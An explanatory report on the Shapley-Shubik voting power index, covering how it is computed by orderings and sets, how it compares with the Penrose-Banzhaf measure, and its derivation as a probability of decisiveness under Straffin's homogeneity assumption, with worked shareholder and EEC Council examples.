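# The Shapley-Shubik index of voting power: reading it as a probability of decisiveness, a payoff or an a priori value

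## The voting rule, the index and how to compute it

The Shapley-Shubik index measures how much say a voting rule gives each voter. It applies to bodies that settle proposals by a yes-or-no vote, such as shareholders' meetings, councils of states, and parliaments in which each party votes as a bloc. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, and Martin Shubik, an economist, introduced it in 1954. The index assigns each voter a number from zero to one, and the numbers add up to one.

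A shareholder with 35% of the votes might have a Shapley-Shubik index of 0.45. That number can be read as the probability that the shareholder's vote decides the outcome, as a share of a monetary payoff, or as a valuation of the seat. Each reading has defenders, and they rest on different assumptions about the voters, but the index is computed the same way under all three.

### Yes-or-no rules

The starting point is what game theorists call a simple game. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, a survey chapter, defines it as a list of the sets of voters whose joint "yes" passes a proposal. Those sets win and all others lose. The empty set must lose, the set of all voters must win, and a winning set must stay winning when more voters join it. The voters' opinions and alliances do not enter, and neither does abstention, since each voter has only two options. (The usual word for a set of voters is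 "coalition", which need not mean that its members have agreed on anything.)

Under many rules, each voter casts a fixed number of votes, called a weight, and a proposal passes when the "yes" votes reach a quota. The notation [q; w1, ..., wn] lists the quota first, then the weights. In [3; 2, 1, 1], voter A has two votes and B and C have one each, so the winning sets are AB, AC and ABC. The shareholder with 35% is voter A in [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]. A and B can pass a proposal together with 55 votes. A and C have only 50, so without B, A needs two of the three shareholders with 15 votes each. The other four voters can also win without A, with 65 votes.

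Weights are a poor guide to a voter's power. In the rule [51; 49, 48, 3], an example from HKUST's lecture notes *Mathematical Models in Economics and Finance*, any two voters reach the quota of 51 and no one does alone. The winning sets are therefore the same as in [2; 1, 1, 1], where everyone has one vote. The voter with 3 votes is in the same position as the voter with 49, so any sensible measure must assign them equal power.

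A voter can also hold votes and have no influence. In the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community in 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, with a quota of twelve. Luxembourg's vote could change the outcome only if the other members in favour had exactly eleven votes between them, which was impossible because their weights were all even. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, use this case to introduce the term dummy, meaning a voter whose vote never makes a difference.

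Some voting rules cannot be expressed as weights and a quota. In the US federal system, for example, a bill becomes law with the support of the President, 51 senators and 218 representatives. Suppose two winning sets of exactly this size make a trade, in which the first gives the second a senator it lacks and receives a representative it lacks in return. The first set now has only 50 senators and the second only 217 representatives, so both lose. This could not happen under a weighted rule, because the trade leaves the combined weight of the two sets unchanged, so at least one would still reach the quota. This argument is given in HKUST's notes. The index is still defined for the federal system because it requires only the list of winning sets.

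A voter who belongs to every winning set has a veto. In [3; 2, 1, 1], A has a veto because B and C have only two votes between them, while no voter has one in [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15].

This report distinguishes "decisive" from "pivotal", although many authors use the words interchangeably. A voter is decisive if changing that vote alone would change the outcome. A voter is pivotal in a sequence of votes if the outcome is still open before that voter's turn and settled after it. Suppose that A, B and C say "yes" in that order under [3; 2, 1, 1]. B is pivotal, because A's two votes are not enough and B's makes three. But B is not decisive, because the proposal would still pass with the votes of A and C if B switched to "no". A is decisive but not pivotal. Every sequence has exactly one pivotal voter, whereas a vote can have several decisive voters or none, as when all three voters say "yes"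 under [2; 1, 1, 1].

### Counting orderings

Let the voters join the "yes" side one at a time, in some order. The set of supporters starts empty, which loses, and ends with everybody, which wins. Somewhere along the way one voter turns a losing set into a winning one. The Shapley-Shubik index of a voter is the share of all orderings in which that voter does so:

index of i = (number of orderings in which i is pivotal) / n!

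Here n is the number of voters, and n! = n × (n − 1) × ... × 1 is the number of ways to order them. Three voters have six orderings, so we can list them all for [3; 2, 1, 1].

| Ordering | Running total of votes | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2, 3, 4 | B |
| A, C, B | 2, 3, 4 | C |
| B, A, C | 1, 3, 4 | A |
| B, C, A | 1, 2, 4 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 3, 4 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 2, 4 | A |

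A is pivotal in four of the six orderings, B in one and C in one. The index is therefore 2/3 for A, which has half of the votes, and 1/6 each for B and C. The values sum to one because each ordering has exactly one pivotal voter.

### Counting sets

Five voters already have 120 possible orderings. Whether A is pivotal depends only on which voters join before A, not on the order in which they join or the order of those who join later. It is therefore quicker to go through the sets of voters who could precede A and count the orderings that correspond to each set.

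Take a set S of s voters that does not include voter i. The members of S can line up ahead of i in s! ways, and the remaining n − s − 1 voters can line up behind i in (n − s − 1)! ways. So s!(n − s − 1)! orderings put exactly the members of S before i. If S loses and S together with i wins, then i is pivotal in all of these orderings, and otherwise in none of them. Adding up and dividing by n! gives the second form of the index:

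index of i = sum of s!(n − s − 1)!/n! over all sets S without i that lose alone and win once i joins

The two forms agree because they count the same orderings, the first one by one and the second in batches. Kurz and Napel (2018) give both in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* and note that the second reduces the sum for each voter from n! orderings to 2^(n−1) sets.

For [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], a set of one voter accounts for 1! × 3! = 6 orderings, a set of two for 2! × 2! = 4, and a set of three for 3! × 1! = 6. The empty set and the set of all four other voters account for 24 each, but neither counts toward the index, because no voter can pass a proposal alone and any four voters already have at least 65 votes.

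Voter A, with 35 votes, turns a losing set into a winning one when the set holds between 16 and 50 votes. B is the only single voter that qualifies. All six pairs qualify, with 30 or 35 votes each, as do all four sets of three, with 45 or 50. These sets account for 6 + 24 + 24 = 54 of the 120 orderings, or 9/20, which is the 0.45 in the example.

For B, which has 20 votes, the set must hold between 31 and 50 votes. The qualifying sets are A alone, A with any one of the small holders, and the three small holders together. For C, which has 15 votes, the set must hold between 36 and 50. The qualifying sets are A with D, A with E, and B with both D and E. The sets for D and E follow the same pattern, with the letters changed.

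| Voter | Votes | Sets of one | Sets of two | Sets of three | Orderings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 54 | 9/20 = 0.45 |
| B | 20 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 24 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| C, D, E (each) | 15 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 7/60 ≈ 0.117 |

The counts of orderings add up to 54 + 24 + 3 × 14 = 120, as they must. This sum is a useful check on any hand calculation.

The factor s!(n − s − 1)!/n! equals 1/n times one over the number of sets of size s that the other n − 1 voters can form. Voter i is therefore equally likely to come in any position, and given the position, every set of predecessors of the right size is equally likely. The factor is larger for very small and very large sets than for those in the middle because there are fewer of them. With five voters it is 1/5 for the empty set and 1/30 for a pair. In the larger example, voter A is never pivotal in first or last place,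 is pivotal a quarter of the time in second place (when B came first), and is always pivotal in third or fourth place. A's index is the average of 0, 1/4, 1, 1 and 0, which is 0.45.

### The Penrose-Banzhaf measure

Orderings are not the only thing one can count. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure of a voter is the probability that the voter is decisive when every other voter says "yes" or "no" by the toss of a fair coin, independently of the rest. All 2^(n−1) sets of other voters who might say "yes" are then equally likely. The calculation uses the same list of sets as before, but each one now has the same weight:

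measure of i = (number of sets S without i that lose alone and win once i joins) / 2^(n−1)

In [3; 2, 1, 1], A turns three of the four possible sets of other voters from losing to winning (B, C, and B with C), while B and C each do so only for the set containing A alone. The values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. For the five-voter rule, the denominator is 16 and the numerators come from the table. A's numerator is 1 + 6 + 4 = 11, so the measure is 11/16 for A, 5/16 for B, and 3/16 each for C, D and E.

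If every voter decides by coin toss, a voter's chance of getting the result he or she voted for equals one half plus half the voter's Penrose-Banzhaf measure. For A in [3; 2, 1, 1] that chance is 7/8. By Felsenthal and Machover's count, Luxembourg was on the successful side in 32 of the 64 possible divisions of the Council in 1958, purely by luck. Its Penrose-Banzhaf measure is zero, because the measure does not count success due to luck.

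The values add up to 5/4 in the small example and 25/16 in the larger one. These probabilities need not add up to one, because more than one voter can be decisive in the same vote. If A and B say "yes" and C says "no" under [3; 2, 1, 1], A and B are both decisive, since the proposal fails if either switches to "no". The sum is the average number of decisive voters in a vote.

Many published tables nevertheless show each value divided by the total, so that the column sums to one, and label the result the Banzhaf index. For the five-voter rule this gives 0.44, 0.20 and 0.12 (three times), which are easily confused with the Shapley-Shubik values of 0.45, 0.20 and 0.117 because they are so close. A's chance of being decisive under coin tosses is 11/16, about 0.69, not 0.44, and Napel warns that normalising destroys any meaningful interpretation as a probability.

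Normalising can also mislead in practice. When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, Ireland's normalised value rose. Felsenthal and Machover show that its unnormalised value fell, as did that of every other old member. Ireland's normalised value rose because it had lost less than most. A simpler case is a committee of three with one vote each. Each member is decisive with probability 1/2 under majority rule and 1/4 under unanimity, but the normalised value is 1/3 under both. The Shapley-Shubik index is also 1/3 under both rules, so it cannot show whether a change of quota has made everyone's vote count for less.

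The Shapley-Shubik index and the Penrose-Banzhaf measure never rank two voters in opposite orders under a weighted rule, because a voter with at least as many votes as another never gets a lower value on either. Under other rules they can disagree. Napel cites an eight-member example in which a proposal needs two of the four members of one chamber and must also pass a second chamber under [3; 2, 1, 1, 1]. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is 3/16 for a member of the first chamber and slightly less, 11/64, for a one-vote member of the second. The Shapley-Shubik index reverses the order, at about 0.093 for the first-chamber member and 0.105 for the second-chamber member. Anyone ranking these two seats therefore has to choose a measure and give a reason for the choice.

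### Larger bodies

A computer can easily go through all the sets for bodies of moderate size. With fifteen voters there are about 1.3 trillion orderings but only 16,384 sets to check for each voter. Napel describes a convenient way to program this, in which each set is represented by a whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1, where n is the number of voters. The number's binary digits show who is in the set (1) and who is out (0), so 21, which is 10101 in binary, stands for the first, third and fifth of five voters. This works for any simple game, weighted or not, whereas ready-made online calculators usually require a weighted rule, or a combination of up to three weighted rules that a proposal must satisfy at once.

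Each further voter doubles the number of sets, so enumeration eventually becomes too slow. If the weights are whole numbers and many sets have the same total, generating functions help. For voter A in the five-voter rule, multiply one factor for each of the other voters:

(1 + x^20)(1 + x^15)^3 = 1 + 3x^15 + x^20 + 3x^30 + 3x^35 + x^45 + 3x^50 + x^65

Each exponent is a vote total, and its coefficient is the number of sets with that total. Three sets, for instance, hold 35 votes. A is decisive for totals from 16 to 50, and the coefficients in that range are 1, 3, 3, 1 and 3, which add up to the 11 found above. The Shapley-Shubik index also requires the sizes of the sets, which a second variable can track. If each factor is written as 1 + yx^w, the exponent of y is the number of voters in the set. Irwin Mann and Shapley applied the method to the US Electoral College in 1962.

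They had earlier used random sampling on the same problem. A program draws orderings at random and counts how often each voter is pivotal. The resulting frequencies are unbiased estimates of the index, with a standard error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. For a voter whose true index is 0.45, ten thousand orderings give a standard error of about 0.005. That is enough to distinguish A from B in the example, but comparing two nearly equal seats in a large assembly may need far more draws or an exact method.

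### Where the index came from

Shapley and Shubik (1954) wrote *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* for people who design legislatures. They worried that the mathematical structure of a voting system can hide a bias that its designers neither intended nor suspected. They offered a way to work out the division of power in advance, from the rules alone, and applied it to the US Congress among other bodies. The technique came from cooperative game theory, where Shapley had a year earlier published a general method for valuing a player's position.

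Interpreting the orderings has caused trouble ever since. According to Felsenthal and Machover (1996), in *Alternative forms of the Shapley value and the Shapley-Shubik index*, Shapley and Shubik suggested reading an ordering as a ranking of voters by enthusiasm for the proposal, keenest first. The pivotal voter is then the least keen of those whose support the proposal needs, and so the one best placed to ask for concessions. But Shapley and Shubik also called the scheme "just a convenient conceptual device", a remark that Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, quote against colleagues who take the scheme as a description of how voters behave. Ten years after the original paper, Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, included both a probability and a payoff in his account of the index. He described it as a voter's chance of being the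 last member to join a minimal winning coalition, and added that this position is presumably attractive because its holder can control the distribution of the winnings.

Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist, published a probabilistic measure of voting power in 1946, before Shapley and Shubik, with the newly founded United Nations in mind. He defined a voter's power as the amount by which the chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. That is half of the present-day Penrose-Banzhaf measure, and Penrose doubled it in a short book of 1952. Hardly anyone in the field noticed his work. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, arrived at much the same idea in 1965 while criticising weighted voting as a route to "one person, one vote". Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, argue that the neglect of Penrose did lasting damage because the subject seemed to begin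 with Shapley and Shubik, so people took all measurement of voting power to be a branch of cooperative game theory and treated influence over a decision as if it were a share of a prize.

The index has three readings. As a probability, 0.45 is the chance that the shareholder with 35 votes is decisive on a proposal, assuming that all five voters judge it by a common standard, each is equally likely to approve it, and every level of that likelihood is equally probable (the homogeneity assumption). As a payoff, it is the average share of a fixed prize that this shareholder can expect when the winners bargain over how to divide it. As an a priori value, it is what the 35-vote seat is worth under the rule to someone who does not yet know who the voters will be or what they will want.

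## Deriving the index as a probability of being decisive

An index of 0.45 can be a probability only if something is random, and writers on voting power do not always say what is random. Ruff and Pukelsheim (2010) complain in *A probabilistic synopsis of binary decision rules* that a stated probability may refer to the voters, the orders in which they could line up, the possible divisions into "yes" and "no", or the proposals on the agenda.

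Straffin (1988), in *The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities*, quotes Shapley and Shubik's account, in which everyone is willing to vote for a bill and they vote in random order. A shareholder who wants to know how often their vote will matter is in a different situation, because proposals may fail and everyone may vote at once.

Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, argue that calculating a voter's probability of being decisive requires both the voting rule and a description of the voters' behaviour. This description assigns a probability to each possible division of the voters. The Shapley-Shubik index follows from a simple assumption about that behaviour.

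### A common standard

Philip Straffin, an American mathematician, published the homogeneity assumption in 1977. Every proposal has an acceptance probability p, the chance that a voter says "yes" to it. Under the assumption, p is the same for all voters but varies from one proposal to the next, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Given p, the voters decide independently.

In one picture of this, each proposal has a merit between 0 and 1. Each voter draws a new random threshold on the same scale for every proposal and votes "yes" if the proposal's merit exceeds it. A proposal with merit 0.9 exceeds most thresholds and usually passes by a wide margin, one at 0.1 has almost no chance, and those near 0.5 are controversial.

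Voters who share a standard can still vote differently. With five voters and p = 0.7, the chance that all five vote the same way is about 17%.

Petróczy and Csató (2026) still use this assumption in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, where they call p the "level of acceptability" and give the assumption as a reason for applying the Shapley-Shubik index to the Council. They think the member states' preferences are similar rather than independent, so support from some countries makes support from others more likely. Recorded votes could count for or against this judgement about the Council.

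Straffin contrasted homogeneity with the independence assumption, under which each voter's p is drawn separately. One voter may then be almost certain to approve a proposal that another is almost certain to reject.

### The probability that a proposal passes

To compare the two assumptions, it helps to begin with a formula that allows every voter a different acceptance probability. If voter j says "yes" with probability p_j, independently of the others, a proposal passes with probability

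F(p_1, ..., p_n) = sum over all winning sets S of (product of p_j for j in S) × (product of 1 − p_j for j not in S)

Each term is the chance that exactly the members of S say "yes". Guillermo Owen introduced this function in 1972 and called it the multilinear extension. It extends the voting rule because it matches the rule when every p_j is 0 or 1: F is 1 if the voters with p_j = 1 form a winning set and 0 otherwise. It is multilinear because its graph against any one of the probabilities is a straight line when the others stay fixed.

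Under [3; 2, 1, 1], a proposal passes if A and at least one of B and C say "yes", so

F = p_A (p_B + p_C − p_B p_C)

Suppose that p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.6 and p_C = 0.5. The probability that at least one of B and C says "yes" is then 0.8, so the proposal passes with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If p_A rises by 0.1 to 1, the probability of passing rises by 0.08 to 0.8, so the slope is 0.8. This is also the probability that A is decisive, since A's vote changes the outcome exactly when at least one of B and C says "yes".

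The same is true for any voter and any rule. Freixas and Pons, in *Using the multilinear extension to study some probabilistic power indices*, derive it by splitting F according to the vote of voter i:

F = p_i × F(i says "yes") + (1 − p_i) × F(i says "no")

The partial derivative with respect to p_i equals F(i says "yes") − F(i says "no"). A "yes" from i never makes a passing proposal fail, so this difference is the probability that i is decisive, meaning that the proposal passes with i's "yes" and fails with i's "no". This probability does not contain p_i, so when votes are independent, a voter's own inclination has no effect on how often that voter is decisive. In the example, B's probability of being decisive is p_A (1 − p_C) = 0.45.

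### The theorem and its proof

Now give every voter the same p. The probability that voter i is decisive becomes a function of this one number, the decisiveness function f_i(p). To write it down, take a set S of s voters that does not include i. The members of S all say "yes" with probability p^s, and the other n − s − 1 voters all say "no" with probability (1 − p)^(n−s−1). Adding up over the sets that make i decisive gives

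f_i(p) = sum of p^s (1 − p)^(n−s−1) over all sets S without i that lose alone and win once i joins

This is the answer for a proposal whose p we know. For a proposal drawn at random, we average f_i(p) over all values of p, which under the uniform distribution means integrating it from 0 to 1. Each set S contributes

integral of p^s (1 − p)^(n−s−1) from 0 to 1 = s!(n − s − 1)!/n!

The right-hand side is each set's coefficient in the formula for the Shapley-Shubik index. Both sums run over the same sets, so the average of f_i(p) equals the index, a result known as Straffin's theorem.

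This is a beta integral, and we can find its value by repeated integration by parts or by counting. Suppose all n voters pick a number between 0 and 1 at random. If voter i picks p, the chance that exactly the members of S pick lower numbers is p^s (1 − p)^(n−s−1), and the integral is the chance of the same event before we know i's number. The n numbers are equally likely to fall in any order, and exactly the members of S come below i in s!(n − s − 1)! of the n! orders, so the integral equals s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. The factorials therefore don't depend on anyone voting in turn. In the picture of bars on a scale, the proposal takes i's place in the line, and the voters whose bars lie below it say "yes".

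HKUST's notes calculate the index for [3; 2, 1, 1] this way. A is decisive unless B and C both say "no", so f_A(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^2 = 2p − p^2, which integrates to 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 over [0, 1]. B is decisive if A says "yes" and C says "no", so f_B(p) = p(1 − p), which integrates to 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The six orderings gave the same values.

For voter A in [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the sets that A turns from losing to winning are one single voter, six pairs and four sets of three, and therefore

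f_A(p) = p(1 − p)^3 + 6p^2(1 − p)^2 + 4p^3(1 − p)

The three terms integrate to 6/120, 24/120 and 24/120, so the average of f_A over p from 0 to 1 is 54/120 = 9/20, which is A's Shapley-Shubik index. At p = 1/2 every product of four factors equals 1/16, so f_A(1/2) = (1 + 6 + 4)/16 = 11/16, which is A's Penrose-Banzhaf measure.

| p | A | B | C, D, E (each) | Sum over all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
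| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.098 | 0.017 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.443 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.313 | 0.188 | 1.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.695 | 0.254 | 0.191 | 1.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.341 | 0.098 | 0.089 | 0.71 |
| Average over all p | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0.117 | 1.00 |

The table also shows how decisiveness depends on a proposal's popularity, which neither index does. On unpopular proposals, A and B are almost equally likely to be decisive, because such a proposal is most likely to pass with the votes of A and B alone. On popular ones, A is decisive more than three times as often as B. If exactly one of the other four voters says "no", A is decisive whoever it is, but B is decisive only if it is A.

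### Why the distribution of p matters

The independence assumption gives the middle value f_i(1/2). F is linear in each probability and the draws are independent, so we can replace every p_j by its average, 1/2. According to HKUST's notes, the shape of the distributions is then irrelevant. Each voter's p could come from the uniform distribution or any other with mean 1/2, and the result would still be the Penrose-Banzhaf measure.

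When all voters share the same random p, we can't replace p with its average, because p is multiplied by itself. Under the uniform distribution, the average of p^2 is 1/3, while the square of the average p is 1/4. The shape of the distribution therefore matters, and a distribution other than the uniform generally gives values different from the index.

| Distribution of the common p | A | B | C, D, E (each) | Sum |
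|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0.117 | 1.00 |
| Density 2p (popular proposals more frequent) | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 1.10 |
| Density 2(1 − p) (unpopular proposals more frequent) | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.90 |
| Density 6p(1 − p) (controversial proposals more frequent) | 0.543 | 0.243 | 0.143 | 1.21 |
| Always 1/2 | 0.688 | 0.313 | 0.188 | 1.56 |

If a chair put only promising proposals on the agenda, and the density of p were 2p, A's chance of being decisive would rise from 0.45 to 0.50. If the agenda contained mostly controversial items, every voter's chance of being decisive would exceed its index. To justify the index as a probability, one must therefore assume both that the voters share a standard and that hopeless, controversial and uncontested proposals come up equally often.

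Another distribution can give the same numbers in a particular body. Suppose that half of all proposals have p = 1/2 − 1/√12 (about 0.211) and half have p = 1/2 + 1/√12 (about 0.789). This distribution has the same mean and variance as the uniform one, which is all that matters for three voters, so A's chance in [3; 2, 1, 1] is again 2/3. In the five-voter rule, however, it is 4/9, or about 0.444, instead of 0.45. Only the uniform distribution gives the index for bodies of every size. Under a unanimity rule with n voters, a voter is decisive when the other n − 1 all say "yes". The index is 1/n, so the average of p^(n−1) must be 1/n for every n, and no other distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 has these averages.

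One can also obtain the index without p, by assigning probabilities directly to the divisions of the voters. Rusinowska (2007), in *Modifying the Hoede-Bakker index to the Shapley-Shubik and Holler-Packel indices*, uses results of Laruelle and Valenciano to list every assignment under which a voter's chance of being decisive equals the index for all voting rules. With three voters, the homogeneity assumption gives probability 1/4 to three "no" votes, 1/4 to three "yes" votes and 1/12 to each of the six other divisions. One can subtract up to 1/12 from every division with an even number of "yes" votes and add the same amount to every division with an odd number. This changes nobody's chance of being decisive, because that chance depends only on the combined probability of each pair of divisions that differ only in that voter's vote. If the full 1/12 is subtracted, a vote of two to one in favour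 never happens. This is unrealistic, but it shows that the index can be the correct probability of decisiveness even where the homogeneity assumption is false.

### How the votes are distributed

Under the homogeneity assumption, every number of "yes" votes is equally likely. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) sets of k voters, and each is the exact set of "yes" voters with probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, by the same integral as before. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1) for every k. With five voters, each count from zero to five has probability 1/6, so the probability of unanimity is 1/3. If each voter tossed a fair coin instead, it would be 1/16. Social choice theorists call the assumption of equally likely counts the impartial anonymous culture.

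The difference grows with the size of the body. Among 100 voters, the number of "yes" votes lies between 45 and 55 in about 73% of cases if everyone tosses a coin, but in only 11 out of 101 cases, or 11%, under the homogeneity assumption, which makes lopsided votes much more common.

In both models, the probability of a division depends only on how many voters say "yes", not on who they are. Statisticians call such votes exchangeable. Ruff and Pukelsheim add that when one voter is left out, the number of "yes" votes among the other n − 1 is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. This again gives the average over positions in an ordering, with the number of other "yes" votes in place of the number of predecessors.

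Two voters with a common p tend to agree. They both say "yes" with probability 1/3 (the average of p^2), both say "no" with probability 1/3, and disagree with probability 1/3. The covariance of their votes, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Each vote has variance 1/4, so the correlation is 1/3. This correlation is the same for every pair of voters, which is a strong assumption for a body with parties or regional blocs. Giving separate groups their own p would relax it.

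Knowing how others voted also makes a voter's own choice easier to predict. If k of the other n − 1 voters say "yes", the remaining voter does so with probability (k + 1)/(n + 1). With four others all in favour, that is 5/6. Ruff and Pukelsheim compare this to the accessus in clerical elections, where members of a minority could go over to the majority to help it reach two thirds. The resemblance is only numerical, because voters in Straffin's model don't react to each other. Their votes tend to agree because they respond to the same proposal.

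### Why the probabilities add up to one

The values of the index add up to one because, under the homogeneity assumption, the average number of decisive voters is one. An individual vote need not have exactly one decisive voter, so a member's value is not the chance of being the only one. In majority voting among three people with one vote each, [2; 1, 1, 1], the vote is unanimous half the time under this assumption. Nobody is then decisive, because one switch leaves a majority of two. The other half of the time, the vote splits two to one, and only the two members of the majority are decisive. Each person is decisive with probability 1/3, and the average number of decisive voters is one, although no vote has exactly one.

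Under [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], nobody is decisive in 43% of votes, exactly one voter is decisive in 30%, and two to four voters are decisive in the remaining 27%. The average number of decisive voters is again one.

The multilinear extension shows why this average does not depend on the voting rule. When all voters accept with the same probability p, raising p raises everyone's acceptance probability at once, so the slope of the passing probability is the sum of the individual slopes, f_1(p) + ... + f_n(p). Integrating this sum from 0 to 1 gives the total rise in the passing probability, which is 1 because a proposal fails if nobody supports it and passes if everyone does.

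The fixed average also explains why the index is the same under majority rule and unanimity in a committee of three, a result that Ruff and Pukelsheim call "rather strange". The number of decisive voters in a given vote depends on the rule. Under unanimity, all three voters are decisive when all say "yes", and only the "no" voter is decisive when exactly two say "yes". But each of these cases has probability 1/4, so the average is still 3 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 1.

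Haimanko (2025), in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, discusses the worry that an index with a fixed total is in effect normalised, perhaps artificially, and may be unfit for comparing a voter's influence under different rules. This worry is only partly justified for the probability reading, because the derivation does not divide by a total. If p is uniform, a member of the committee of three is decisive as often under unanimity as under majority rule. The other two must disagree under majority rule and must both say "yes" under unanimity, and each event has probability 1/3. A critic who finds it implausible that the quota makes no difference should therefore object to the uniform distribution.

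The total of one also depends on voters having only two options. *A probabilistic re-view on Felsenthal and Machover's "The measurement of voting power"* (Birkmeier and Pukelsheim, 2014) lets each voter abstain with probability t and applies the usual model to the rest. With n voters, the probabilities of being decisive then add up to 1 + t + t^2 + ... + t^(n−1). For three voters who each abstain one time in ten, this is 1.11. The total is still the same for all rules, but it is no longer one, so a voter's probability of being decisive no longer equals that voter's share of the total.

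### Being decisive and being on the winning side

When voters decide by fair coin flips, Penrose's formula gives a voter's probability of being on the winning side as one half plus half the probability of being decisive. The formula fails under the homogeneity assumption. In the majority vote of three, the vote is then unanimous half the time, which puts everyone on the winning side, and two of the three voters are on the winning side the other half of the time. Each voter's probability of being on the winning side is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6, whereas Penrose's formula would give 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

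If the same three people voted by tossing coins, each would be decisive with probability 1/2 and on the winning side with probability 3/4. When they share a standard, each is decisive with probability 1/3 and on the winning side with probability 5/6. People who judge proposals alike vote together more often, so each of them is on the winning side more often but is decisive less often.

In larger assemblies, the gap between the probability of being on the winning side and the probability of being decisive is wide. Ruff and Pukelsheim calculate that under majority rule with an odd number of voters, winners outnumber losers by (n + 1)/2 on average, so each voter wins with probability (3n + 1)/(4n), which approaches 3/4 as the assembly grows. A member of a 101-seat assembly would be on the winning side 75% of the time and decisive 1% of the time. If members voted by coin toss, the figures would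 be 54% and 8%.

When weights are unequal, voters can still be on the winning side much more often than they are decisive. In the five-voter rule, the homogeneity assumption gives A a chance of 0.88 of being on the winning side, B 0.78, and each of the small shareholders 0.75. A shareholder with 15 votes thus gets the desired result three times out of four, but is decisive less than one time in eight. Luxembourg's vote in the Council of 1958 could never make a difference, but if all six governments had judged proposals by a common standard with uniform p, Luxembourg would have been on the winning side 69% of the time.

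*Success versus decisiveness* (2004), a paper on how to assess voting rules for the Council of Ministers, proves that Penrose's link holds for all voting rules only if every division of the voters is equally likely, as with fair coins. For any other distribution, the only general relation is the political theorist Brian Barry's equation, success = decisiveness + luck, where luck means getting the desired result without being decisive. In the vote of three under a common standard, success is 5/6, decisiveness is 1/3 and luck is 1/2.

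Freixas and Pons prove that decisiveness and success rank voters in the same order whenever all voters have the same known probability p of voting yes. Under a weighted rule, a voter with more votes is at least as likely to be decisive as one with fewer, whatever the value of p, so averaging over p cannot reverse the ranking. Shareholders can therefore use the Shapley-Shubik index to rank their chances of being on the winning side, but not to calculate those chances.

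### What one's own vote reveals

So far, the voter has asked for the probability of being decisive before knowing his or her own view of the proposal. Knowing that view would not help predict the other votes if they were coin tosses, but it does help under a common standard, because a voter who likes a proposal has some reason to think that p is high and that others will like it too.

The effect can be large under unanimity rule. A voter is decisive if all n − 1 others say "yes", which has probability 1/n. All n voters say "yes" with probability 1/(n + 1), and any given voter does so with probability 1/2. The probability that all the others say "yes" is therefore 2/(n + 1) if the voter says "yes", but only 2/(n(n + 1)) if the voter says "no".

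| Voters under unanimity | Before knowing one's vote | Given one's own "yes" | Given one's own "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/15 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 2/11 | 1/55 |

With ten voters, someone who supports a proposal is ten times as likely to be decisive as someone who opposes it. Every member has a veto, but an opponent is rarely alone and so is rarely decisive. If each voter decided by tossing a fair coin, the probability of being decisive would be 1/512 in all three columns.

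For other rules, the calculation needs only the two tilted distributions of p. A voter's own "yes" changes the uniform density to 2p, and a "no" changes it to 2(1 − p). The figures for these densities in the five-voter rule are therefore also each voter's chances of being decisive given their own vote. A is decisive with probability 0.50 after voting "yes" and 0.40 after voting "no". For C the probabilities are 0.133 and 0.10. B's probability is 0.20 either way, because B's decisiveness function is symmetric around p = 1/2.

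The index is the average of the two conditional probabilities, so 0.45 is not the chance that A's "yes" will carry a proposal. It would be in a different model, for which Rusinowska gives the required probabilities: if a proposal receives any support, the chance of exactly k "yes" votes must be proportional to 1/k. For three voters, the chances are 6/11 for one "yes" vote, 3/11 for two and 2/11 for three, so most proposals with any support would have a single supporter. For the index to be the probability of being decisive given one's own "no", the pattern must be reversed, so that any opposition most often comes from a single voter.

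## Choosing the event: decisive in one ballot or pivotal in a roll call

The 0.45 derived for shareholder A is the probability that the other four votes split so that A's vote decides the result. The orderings in the definition of the index suggest a different event, in which votes are cast one at a time and A's vote is the one that settles the result. Reading the index as a probability requires both an event and a distribution of votes, and the distribution has to be much more specific for the first event than for the second.

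### Voting in turn

In Shapley and Shubik's model, everyone votes for the bill, in random order, and the last voter needed to pass it gets the credit. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions* that this assumes all voters support the proposal. The credit is then hard to take seriously, since in [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], a bill that all five shareholders support would still pass if the shareholder who gets the credit voted against it. Felsenthal and Machover agree with the objection and call the model "highly artificial".

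Shapley and Shubik had noticed that a queue of opponents, though still unanimous, gives the same numbers if the credit goes to the voter who makes defeat certain. Suppose that A, B and C all say "no" in that order under [3; 2, 1, 1]. A makes defeat certain, because B and C together have only two of the three votes needed. A is also pivotal if all three say "yes" in the reverse order, C, B, A. The same is true under every rule, because "no" votes defeat a proposal once the remaining voters cannot win on their own. The pivot in a queue of "no" votes is therefore the pivot in the same queue of "yes" votes read backwards.

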